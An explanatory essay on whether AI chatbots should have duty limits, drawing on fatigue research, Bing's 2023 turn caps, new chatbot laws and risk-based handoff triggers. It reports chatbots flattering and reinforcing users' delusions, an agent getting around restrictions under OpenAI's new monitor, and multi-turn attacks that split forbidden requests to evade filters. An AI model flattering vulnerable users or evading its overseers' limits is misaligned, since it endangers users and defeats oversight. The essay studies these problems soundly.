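# Should AI Assistants Have Duty Limits Like Fatigued Professionals?

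## What a duty limit is and what it would mean for an AI assistant

A duty limit is a rule that ends or interrupts work after a fixed amount, however tired or alert the worker is. Doctors in training, airline pilots and truck drivers all have duty limits. Trainee doctors in the United States may work no more than 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). In the European Union, the limit is 48 hours. Regulations also cap the hours a pilot may fly, which Healthy Debate (2025), a Canadian health site, contrasts with the many hospitals that still expect trainees to work for 24 hours without rest.

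Whether AI assistants need something similar became a practical question once people reported being harmed during extremely long conversations with chatbots. Jacob Irwin is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to his lawsuit, as reported by Good Morning America, he went from using the chatbot 10 to 15 times a day to sending it over 1,400 messages in 48 hours, an average of about one every two minutes, day and night. Irwin alleges that ChatGPT's praise for his delusional ideas left him dangerously attached to it and detached from reality. Similar suits were joined in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco in February 2026, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which publishes the plaintiffs' side. The Pulitzer Center has described a support group, The Human Line, for people who fell into delusions after talking to chatbots for hours.

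Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist quoted in the newsletter article *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, calls such cases rare and more likely in people who already have mental-health problems. He says that people without that history who run into trouble have typically been chatting for hours, often instead of sleeping or eating. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

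These accounts don't establish that the length of the conversations caused the harm. The start of a manic episode may itself make someone sleep little and type a great deal, and news stories rarely cover long conversations that end well. Still, long hours appear in these accounts often enough to make the comparison with tired doctors worth taking seriously. Whether the comparison holds depends on why limits on hours make sense for people.

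### Why clocks work for people

Tewari, Soliz and colleagues explain in *Does our sleep debt affect patients' safety?* (2011) that fatigue has two main drivers. The first is pressure to sleep, which builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The second is the body clock, a rhythm of about 24 hours that brings alertness to its lowest point in the early morning.

*Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (Dawson and Reid, 1997) compared the effects of staying awake and drinking. According to Tewari and colleagues' summary of the results, after 17 hours awake (midnight for someone who got up at seven in the morning), people's performance on psychomotor tests had dropped to its level at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05 percent. After 24 hours, it matched the level at 0.10 percent. NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety and health, notes in its training for nurses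 that the American limit for driving is 0.08 percent and that some countries set theirs at 0.05 or lower. In the studies of pilots reviewed in *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting*, measurable decline began slightly later, at about 18 to 21 hours awake, and working memory declined before flight performance.

An ordinary night without sleep mixes the effects of time awake and the body clock, because people have been awake longest in the small hours. To separate the two, sleep laboratories keep volunteers away from clocks and daylight and have them live on "days" of almost 43 hours. The body clock cannot follow such a long cycle and drifts out of step with waking and sleeping. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) describes how volunteers on this schedule did on a test of matching symbols to digits. At ten in the evening, being awake for 25 hours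 made little difference. At six in the morning, people still did fairly well if they had been up for only 5 to 10 hours, but very badly if they had been up for 20 to 25. Each effect therefore makes the other worse. The driving-simulator study *The effect of time on task, sleep deprivation, and time of day* reports that time spent on the task also adds to sleepiness. It cites research putting the risk of a fatal highway crash at four in the morning at eleven times the daytime risk.

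Tired people's own sense of how alert they are is an unreliable guide to when they should stop. Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance*, put 17 healthy young adults through the same kind of long "days". Nine had sleep time equivalent to 5.6 hours in every 24. These nine took about 0.3 seconds on average to respond to a signal on a screen at their best hours, and 2.6 seconds at their worst, late in a long waking period and during the biological night. All 17 also rated how alert they felt. That rating was the best single predictor of performance, but still a poor one. Of the fifth of sessions in which people felt most alert, 56 percent contained at least one lapse, a response slower than half a second. Adding hours awake, lost sleep and the phase of the body clock raised the share of variation the researchers' model explained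 from a little over half to 73 percent.

The mismatch grows with time. Bermudez and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people short of sleep reported that their alertness had levelled off within a few days, while their performance kept falling for weeks.

The case for hour limits is that an employer can measure hours without relying on the worker, and hours give information about fatigue that the worker's own judgement lacks. But they are a crude measure. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues found in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss* (2004) that vulnerability to lost sleep is a lasting personal trait. A single limit will therefore be too strict for some people and too lax for others. Osborne and Parshuram add in *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* (2014) that a trainee doctor's fatigue also comes from workload,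 night work and family life. One response is a fatigue risk management system (FRMS), an operator's approved, data-driven programme for controlling fatigue, which can justify departures from fixed hour limits.

Limits on hours also depend on the fact that rest reverses fatigue. Tewari and colleagues note that Randy Gardner, who stayed awake for 264 hours in 1965 for a high school project, recovered normal mental function after a few nights of sleep.

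### What a language model has instead of hours

A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. A session is one continuous conversation, or one continuous run of an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor). Each session has a single context, which is the text the model reads before each reply, including the conversation so far. The context may be only a few lines at turn 1, but by turn 300 it includes 299 earlier exchanges, unless the software has cut or condensed the older ones to save room.

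Nothing else builds up in the model, because it has no body and no growing need for sleep, and answering a thousand other people in the meantime does not change it. Given the same context, it will respond much the same way at four in the morning as at noon, apart from the random variation that developers build into its choice of words.

A pause therefore does nothing for the model. Suppose a user stops at midnight, sleeps, and returns to the same session at eight. The user is rested, but the model processes the same text as before, plus one new message. If the accumulated context had made its replies worse by midnight, the eight-hour wait will not have improved them.

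Like the tired doctor, the user gets tired in a long chat, and a break may help them a lot. If the assistant also gets worse, the remedy has to be a change in the text it reads.

The unit of a limit matters for the same reason. Minutes track the sleep a user is losing, while tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, track how much text has built up. Turns are easy to count and explain, but they measure neither very well.

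*DischargeBench* (2026), a test of models that explain discharge instructions to simulated hospital patients, ends conversations in several ways. A supervising program can end a conversation once it is complete, but only after at least ten turns, so that it does not stop after the opening pleasantries. Otherwise, the conversation stops at 100 turns, or earlier if a reply still fails a severe check after two retries or the context grows too long for the model to continue. The 100-turn ceiling is a hard limit, or cap. This is a duty limit for an AI assistant that is set in turns, minutes, messages or tokens and applies without any judgement of risk. The stop after failed checks is close to a risk-based trigger, a rule that acts when measured signs of danger in a conversation pass a threshold. Running out of context also ends long conversations, but it is a technical failure rather than a safety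 measure.

### What a limit could cover and what could follow

A duty limit could apply to a single session or to a user's total time in a day. Limiting the session is the most obvious choice, but a user who reaches the end of one session can open another within seconds. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of two chatbots, gives the example of a brooding user with signs of delusional thinking who talks to ChatGPT for a couple of hours at a time, several times in one day. A three-hour session cap would not affect this user, but a daily cap would, provided the company can recognise the same user across sessions.

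An AI agent may run with no user present to lose sleep, so the concern shifts to mistakes that build on earlier mistakes. Stopping the agent abruptly can also do harm if it leaves a database half updated.

When a limit or a trigger takes effect, the mildest consequence is a reminder that suggests a break or restates that the user is talking to an AI, without ending the conversation. ChatGPT already suggests breaks during very long sessions. A restart continues the work in a new session, with either an empty context or a summary of the old session. This choice affects safety because, as OpenAI observed in May 2026, signs of danger can be scattered across many messages, and an empty context would lose these signs. OpenAI uses short safety summaries to carry them forward.

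A stop ends the service, at least for a while, and leaves the user to find help or company elsewhere. A handoff transfers responsibility for a task or person from one worker or system to another. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* describes moving sensitive conversations from some models to safer ones. In the debate over duty limits, though, a handoff nearly always means a transfer to a person.

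The person who takes over from the assistant depends on the setting. In customer service it is a support agent. For someone in distress it might be a clinician, a crisis line or a family member, and for a software agent it is usually the user who assigned the task. In August 2025 OpenAI was directing suicidal users to the 988 line in the US and Samaritans in the UK. It sent conversations about plans to harm others to a small team of human reviewers, who could ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. The company was also exploring a network of licensed therapists and messages to a trusted contact.

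Most of what chatbots do today for people in crisis falls short of a handoff, in which someone else accepts responsibility for the person. Giving someone a phone number is only a referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) classifies the limits that chatbots state about themselves, such as being unable to check on the user tomorrow or call the emergency services. In one test conversation in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, the simulated user agreed to call 988, then reported being in an ambulance and finally at the hospital, while still typing to ChatGPT. ChatGPT kept responding positively, with no way to verify whether anyone had answered the phone.

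### Three positions and where they part

Supporters of hard limits want every conversation to stop at a set length, because applying a fixed limit requires no judgement about the user's state of mind. Supporters of risk-based triggers would let conversations run and bring in a human only when measured signs of danger appear. A third group would keep the service going but restart the model with a clean context, because they think the accumulated text is the problem.

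Much of the disagreement is about whether risk rises with the length of a conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested chatbots on simulated users and found that concerning behaviour increased over the turns on average, but individual conversations followed four different paths. Some stayed at low risk throughout, some got worse gradually, some went wrong just after the first turn and stayed that way, and some got worse and then improved. A cap on length fits the gradual path best. It would come too late for conversations that go wrong early, and it might cut off one that was recovering.

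A second dispute is whether caps have worked in other professions. Osborne and Parshuram argue that shorter shifts for trainee doctors have not made patients measurably safer, and one reason they suggest is that shorter shifts mean more handovers between doctors, which cause problems of their own. Handovers from AI to humans can cause problems too. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. Human agents could generally rescue chats that had gone beyond the AI's abilities, but the rescued chats took 19 percent longer than comparable chats that humans handled from the start. Human help was much less effective once the customer's mood had worsened, so a handoff that waits for clear signs of distress may come when it is least likely to help.

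Two numbers describe how well a trigger detects danger. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it catches in time, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations on which it fires. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), which proposes adding up signs of risk over a whole conversation, recommends comparing any such system with a simple count of turns. This is sensible because a trigger that does no better than the count has no advantage over a cap. The comparison can also expose a weak test. In one of the paper's datasets, the turn count separated harmful from harmless conversations perfectly because all the harmful ones had three turns and all the harmless ones had one.

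## The case for hard limits on conversations

A company can enforce a cap with a simple counter, without knowing whether the user is manic, lonely or revising for an exam. The alternatives depend on a correct judgement late in a long conversation, when OpenAI admits its safeguards can become less reliable. Because the counter runs outside the conversation, nothing a user types can change the count, even if they persuade the chatbot that a dangerous question is research for a novel.

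A cap on conversation length still works when a detector fails. Suppose the detector catches eight in every ten harmful conversations. Without a cap, the other two can go on for as long as the user can stay awake, perhaps 48 hours. With a cap of, say, one hour, they end after an hour even though the detector missed them.

Outsiders can also check a cap. A journalist with a test account registered to a 15-year-old can chat for 61 minutes and see whether the service stops. To check a risk-based trigger, the journalist would need a large collection of conversations, experts who agree on which ones were harmful, and access to the company's systems. Limits on truckers' driving hours have the same advantage, because regulators can check them with electronic logs.

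Bernstein (2026) argues in *From Bans to Recalls* that no company selling AI companions can act safely alone, because it would lose users to rivals competing for their attention. Bernstein proposes taking unsafe companion bots for children off the market, but the same reasoning applies to time limits. A company that ends chats after an hour loses its keenest users to competitors, unless the law holds those competitors to the same limit.

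### Rules and standards

Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard, analysed this kind of choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A rule settles what is allowed before anyone acts, while a standard leaves part of that question to whoever judges the act afterwards. In Kaplow's example, a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard.

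A speed limit of 55 takes more work to write than a standard that forbids excessive speed, because someone has to study roads and accidents to choose the number. But the limit is easier to apply. Under the standard, every driver has to guess what a court would call excessive, and every court has to work it out again. If writing the rule takes *W* more effort than writing the standard, and each application takes *a* less, the rule saves effort overall after *W*/*a* applications. Rules therefore suit situations that are frequent and similar, and few situations are as frequent as a conversation with a chatbot.

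People usually object that rules restrict harmless cases and miss harmful ones. A one-hour cap, for example, cuts off a teenager practising French but does nothing about a conversation that turns dangerous in its second minute.

Kaplow points out that much of this misfit comes from rules being simple, which they don't have to be. A speed limit could vary with the weather and the vehicle. "End the chat when a classifier's risk score passes 0.8" is also a rule in Kaplow's sense, because it is fixed in advance. Software can apply it for almost nothing, so a one-hour cap loses much of its advantage in running costs. The cap is still far cheaper to write than a good classifier is to build, and far easier for outsiders to check. But because it is so cheap to write, a company can pick a number without doing the research that would justify it.

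### Bing's five turns

The best-known example is from February 2023, when Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. After a week of testing, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or give replies "not necessarily helpful or in line with our designed tone". A few testers had chatted for two hours. Microsoft said the problems arose because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

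Some replies were much stranger than that description suggests. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes a transcript published by *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, in which the chatbot declared its love and insisted that Roose was unhappily married. In another exchange, Bing insisted it was still 2022 and told a user who disagreed, "You have not been a good user."

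Microsoft responded with a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* repeated that very long sessions can confuse the model, and reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared the context. Users could therefore keep chatting in new sessions until they reached the daily limit.

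The company had reported trouble at 15 questions, yet it set the cap at 5, probably because its usage figures showed that most people didn't exceed 5 turns, so a limit there would annoy few of them. That is a sensible way to choose a number in a hurry, but it gives little indication of where the danger begins. The figures also leave out conversations of more than 5 turns but fewer than 50 messages, and the cap cut all of those short, including any that were going well.

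gHacks' *More Chatting, More Learning* reports that Microsoft's own testers had missed the problem because their sessions were not usually long or intricate. This may be the episode's best argument for caps. A company that has only tested short conversations doesn't know how its product behaves in long ones, and a cap can keep the public within the tested range until the company has tested longer ones.

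Five days after imposing the limits, Microsoft raised them to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. There had been a backlash on social media, and Endicott's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes the company's promise to "bring back longer chats". On 8 March Microsoft raised the limits again, to 10 and 120. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, said engineers were making steady progress on quality and now had the confidence to expand testing, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again*. By the end of the month, about six weeks after Microsoft imposed the limits, both had quadrupled, reaching 20 turns per session and 200 per day according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023).

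People who distrust companies will see a safety measure that Microsoft weakened as soon as customers complained, while people who trust engineers will see a temporary fix for a faulty product, loosened as the fault receded. Microsoft didn't report in either post how often Bing misbehaved before and after the cap, so we can't tell from this case whether the cap worked. The case does show that how long a cap should last depends on the reason for it. A limit that exists because the model gets confused should be loosened as models improve, but a better model is no reason to change a limit that exists because a 14-year-old needs to sleep.

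### Character.AI's limit for teenagers

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, adopted a limit of the second kind. It already notified users after an hour in a session. In late October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit as the date approached. They could still make videos and stories with the characters afterwards.

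In explaining the decision, the company mentioned questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content controls worked perfectly. This is a serious argument for limiting the amount of chat, because filters examine messages. If the harm lies in spending every evening with a character instead of with friends, there may be no single message for a filter to catch.

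Still, Character.AI is weak evidence for a permanent cap. The company used its two-hour limit to phase out chat for teenagers, and the limit lasted less than a month. If executives believed limited chat was safe for teenagers, they could have kept the cap. But they may have been responding mainly to lawsuits and political pressure, in which case we can infer little from the ban about whether two hours was too much.

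### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) first put a time interval into the state's chatbot law. Adam's Law went further in September 2026 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). New York's first law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 (summarised in Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*), and its governor signed a second, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), in October 2026. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services for comment in December 2025.

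| Rule | Reminder or stop | After how long | For whom | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Every 3 hours of continuing chat | Users the company knows are under 18 | January 2026 |
| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Stop, unless a parent changes the setting | 1 hour per session, 2 hours per day | Under-18s | July 2027 |
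| New York, companion law | Reminder that the chatbot is not human | At the start, then every 3 hours | All users | November 2025 |
| New York, S9051B | Neither | No time limit on chatting | Under-18s | January 2027 |
| China, December 2025 draft | Reminder to pause | 2 hours of continuous use | All users | Draft for comment |

Adam's Law is the only one of the five that stops anybody. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents blame ChatGPT. The bill passed the state senate 39 to 0 and the assembly 64 to 4 (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). Even OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

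Only a parent can change the limits, so a 17-year-old without a linked parent account gets at most two hours a day. The daily limit applies to total time on all of a company's companion chatbots, so users can't get around it by opening another session, though time on a rival's chatbot doesn't count. A company must either determine its users' ages or apply the limits to everyone, so some adults may be limited too. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

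The law doesn't define a session or specify how long a child must stay away before starting another, so a company might treat a five-minute break as enough. It also deletes SB 243's three-hour reminder without setting a later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the year after signing. If the deletion does too, minors will lose the reminder six months before they gain the time limits. From July 2027 companies must give usage reminders again, but the law sets no interval for them.

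New York's companion law has a similar gap. Davis Polk points out that it doesn't say when one interaction ends and the next begins, so it isn't clear whether a user who puts the phone down for dinner has restarted the three-hour clock. A cap is hard to check when the thing it counts is undefined, yet penalties under the law can reach $15,000 per day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

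New York's newer law restricts the text that the model reads when it talks with minors, though they can still chat all night. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes a dozen kinds of feature that the law bans for minors. One is the use of personal or health information that the chatbot acquired from the user more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session.

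A federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, would combine the two approaches by limiting both time and memory on children's accounts. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) justifies these limits on the grounds that prolonged conversations increase the risk of "chatbot drift". Even if a model's behaviour does drift in long conversations, minutes are a poor measure of that drift. A time limit is easier to defend as a way to stop chatbots from taking up a child's evening.

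Reminders remain more common than hard limits. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that most people ignore warning labels and will click through chatbot notices as they do cookie banners. Ambrose also opposes mandatory time limits, but anyone who accepts the argument about notices has a reason to prefer a hard limit to a reminder.

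### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that users can evade the limits. Ambrose notes that children can get around a time limit by creating several accounts or borrowing one from a parent or friend. A determined teenager will do this. But the cases that started this debate involved enormous amounts of use, which would make evasion tedious if the cap were fairly low. Jacob Irwin allegedly sent about 700 messages a day, which would have required 14 accounts under Bing's original limit of 50 turns per day, but only four under its later limit of 200.

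A new chat also differs from the old one. If the accumulated text was feeding a delusion, an empty context removes it, at least until the user types it all in again. Adam's Law makes this more likely to help, because its default settings for children also switch off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. (For users of 16 and over there are exceptions, and one of the safeguards the law names for them is a limit on multi-turn conversations.)

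Ambrose also objects that government limits undermine parents and will probably face First Amendment challenges because they restrict access to speech. The objection about parents is weak against Adam's Law, which lets parents adjust every default setting. It has more force for teenagers whose parents won't link an account, or who want someone else to talk to because of their parents. The constitutional objection is a prediction, and the California limits have not yet taken effect.

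A harder objection is that a cap can cut off people with nobody else to turn to. Ambrose reports that a shortage of mental-health professionals affects more than 122 million Americans, and cites a study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice. Chatbots are available when friends and relatives are asleep. Ambrose raises this against outright bans, but a cap has the same effect once the time runs out. Under a two-hour cap, a teenager who chats for two hours after school would have no time left at two in the morning.

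Defenders of caps can answer that two hours a day is far more than any therapist offers, and that someone awake at two in the morning may need sleep more than conversation. The figures on shortages measure how many people lack care, not whether a third hour with a chatbot helps them. But this answer overlooks that some hours matter more than others. A user in crisis might not mention the pills until the third hour, and a limit that ignores the user's state can't allow for that.

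In *Why AI Should Be Able to "Hang Up" on You* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2025), James O'Donnell argues that chatbots' endless availability can deepen delusions and worsen crises, and that companies should let chatbots end conversations when this happens. Companies prefer to redirect users to other topics or to sources of help, but users can easily get around this. But Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, warns in the article that simply stopping a conversation can be dangerous when a user has become dependent on a chatbot or formed an extreme bond with it.

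Anthropic has built a similar feature for a different purpose. In August 2025 it let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. It instructed them not to do so when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. Ending conversations this way depends on the model's judgement, so it can go wrong in the same ways as any other detector. A cap avoids that problem, but it would also cut off the users Anthropic's instruction protects.

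Pistilli's warning applies less to a limit that users know about in advance. Therapists end sessions on time, often with people in distress, and clients learn to expect it. A chatbot could likewise show the time remaining and begin to wind down the conversation ten minutes before the end. The comparison is imperfect, because a therapist who sees that a client is in danger will extend the session, while a hard limit would end the conversation even then.

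A company could exempt users who seem to be in crisis, but it would then need a way to recognise a crisis, and its cap would no longer work without judgement. Users would also soon discover that mentioning suicide gets them another hour. Mistakes would at least do less harm than those of a trigger used without a cap. A false alarm would only give someone more time, and a user whose crisis went unnoticed would still reach a final screen, where the company could show a crisis line.

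## The case for handing off when risk signals appear

A cap depends on how long a conversation has lasted, but danger depends on what is happening in it. Someone who mentions an overdose in their third message needs help within minutes. A risk-based trigger can respond to that message without interrupting a novelist who has spent six hours revising a chapter with the same chatbot and needs no help.

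*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how quickly a crisis can escalate. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, had come to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. On 25 April 2025, he told ChatGPT that he intended to provoke the police into shooting him. ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage his anger, and it urged him to seek help only later, when its safety filters took effect. Police shot and killed him the same day.

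People in danger also tend to need another person more than they need a shorter chat. Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo, of the research institute Data & Society, make this argument in Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users' Mental Health*. When a user writes about self-harm, growing despair or apparent delusions, Singh and Garofalo want the chatbot to stop playing along and connect the user to a crisis line, a local clinic or a licensed professional. They would apply this to any chatbot, because most people who confide in one use a general-purpose product not sold as therapy.

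### How a trigger works

Most safety filters check one message at a time. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* proposes a second layer, called Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA), that scores the whole session. It targets sessions in which every message looks acceptable but the conversation as a whole does not. For example, a user might split a request for forbidden instructions into a dozen innocent-looking questions.

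After each turn, the software updates three signals:

- **Drift** measures how far the conversation has moved from its starting point. The software converts the user's opening request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for a summary of the conversation so far, and compares the two.
- **Accumulation** measures how much the assistant has revealed about particular people, organisations and places. Each new fact adds weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. The software also squares the share of a profile that the assistant has filled in, so the last few facts count for much more than the first few.
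- **Compliance** measures whether the assistant is refusing less often than it was. The software fits a straight line to its refusals over the last six turns, and the signal rises if the line slopes downwards.

The simplest way to combine the signals is to put each on a scale from 0 to 1 and take a weighted sum:

risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × accumulation + 0.20 × compliance

By default, the system issues a warning at a score of 0.45. A session with a drift of 0.3, an accumulation of 0.5 and a compliance signal of 0.7 scores 0.105 + 0.225 + 0.14 = 0.47, just above that threshold.

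To test the score, the researchers needed harmful and harmless sessions of equal length. In the older dataset, counting turns was enough to separate gradual attacks from the shorter comparison conversations, many of which were themselves single-message attacks. The researchers therefore generated 1,200 new sessions with exactly eight user messages each. Half were harmful and half were harmless "twins" on matching topics, so neither counting turns nor spotting a sensitive subject would be enough to tell them apart.

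On this fairer test, the weighted sum did little better than guessing. Given one harmful and one harmless session, it scored the harmful one higher about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance. Some of its mistakes came from the accumulation signal. In one group of harmful sessions, the user gathered facts about a private individual, while the matching harmless sessions asked about figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. The answers about famous people named more people and places, so the signal rated them as more dangerous. The drift signal can also overrate harmless sessions, because ordinary conversations change topic. In another test with sessions of equal length, the weighted sum usually scored real, harmless chats higher than attacks.

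A small neural network that tracks the three signals and five other measurements from turn to turn did far better, ranking the pair correctly 99 percent of the time. This fell to 83 percent after a language model reworded the test's stock phrases, which suggests that the network had partly memorised them. A version trained to ignore the type of attack scored 92 percent on both tests. The networks also ranked attacks written by humans well, but the original network caught only about a fifth of them when it used the alarm threshold from the artificial sessions. A company using such a system would have to reset the threshold based on its own conversations.

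A running score is also slow, because the compliance signal needs several turns of history to show a trend. It would miss a crisis that unfolds in three messages. The framework is meant to run alongside filters that check each message, and an emergency trigger would need both the score and the filters.

CRA screens for users trying to get something harmful out of the assistant, not for users in distress. A trigger for distress would need different signals, such as mentions of lost sleep, growing hopelessness, or an assistant that agrees with everything. Software could add these up in the same way, but CRA's test results don't show how well that would work.

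### From a score to a response

Once the score crosses the threshold, CRA recommends increasingly strict responses. The system first asks users to clarify what they want, then adds obstacles such as extra confirmations, then switches to a more cautious model, and ends the session only if the risk persists.

When a user is in distress, the chatbot might first send a grounding message, in which it stops agreeing and mentions, say, that it is four in the morning and the user hasn't slept. A safer model could take over next. The company could then pause the conversation, ask a human to review it, and finally alert an emergency contact. Each step should require stronger evidence than the last because false alarms do more harm as the response escalates, from a remark about the time that wastes a few seconds to a police visit that can be dangerous.

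Users also need a way to return to normal service. CRA suggests keeping precautions in place until the risk has stayed low for a while, so that one innocent message doesn't switch them off. It also proposes a "decision certificate", a short record of which signals contributed most and what part of the conversation raised them. Users can cite this record in an appeal, and reviewers can check it. The certificate leaves out the exact thresholds because they would help people evade the system.

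### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI uses several triggers, and the mildest changes only how ChatGPT replies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries as short, factual notes about suicide, self-harm and harm to others, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. The company keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If someone writes on Monday about wanting to die and on Tuesday asks about doses of a common medicine, the question looks ordinary unless ChatGPT has a note about Monday's message.

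In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, these and related updates improved safe responses by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50 percent improvement could be a rise from 40 to 60 percent, which would leave 40 percent of replies unsafe, or from 60 to 90 percent, which would leave 10 percent unsafe. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and any mistake in a summary could also affect later conversations.

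OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a monitor that can pause an agent's session and alert the user if the agent seems to be bypassing a limit. The user can then inspect the work and let it continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI built the monitor after a model designed to work alone for very long periods got around restrictions during internal use. The monitor follows the agent's whole run because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something the user would never have approved.

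OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards in place. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. The first version was deliberately cautious, and the company has since been adjusting it to interrupt less often. A pause suits this setting because a false alarm usually causes little more than a delay, while pausing a conversation with a frightened person is riskier.

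OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that when automated systems flag an account or conversation for possible violence, trained staff read it in context, including any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for closer investigation, and banned users can appeal. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

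OpenAI has added a way to alert someone the user knows to a self-harm concern. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in.

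Telling the user first gives them a chance to reach out themselves, and human review should prevent some false alarms. But the feature protects only people who set it up in advance, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone already in crisis may find the setup difficult. NPR also estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If the software sent 1 percent of them to reviewers, the reviewers would receive about one case a minute.

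Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts, again after human review. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested these alerts in 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Even if the delay came from linking the accounts rather than detecting the risk, a parent who had just set up the controls would reasonably have expected them to work.

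### Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, became convinced that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs for about three weeks, in a conversation that, according to Nolan, lasted 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. Brooks stopped believing this with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

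Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He ran some of them through classifiers (programs that sort messages into categories) that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab and released that March. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. The news site Futurism adds that more than 90 percent affirmed that he was unique.

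These classifiers mostly flagged the chatbot's behaviour rather than the user's. A company can therefore sometimes tell that a conversation is going wrong without diagnosing the user. It can check whether its product has been flattering someone for days, and correct the product before involving anyone else. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

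His analysis is limited because he ran the classifiers afterwards, on a conversation he already knew had gone badly. A high rate of flags is useful only if ordinary chats produce far fewer. A daily cap might also have helped. Brooks's 300 hours in three weeks averaged about 14 hours a day, so even a generous limit would have interrupted him without any classifier.

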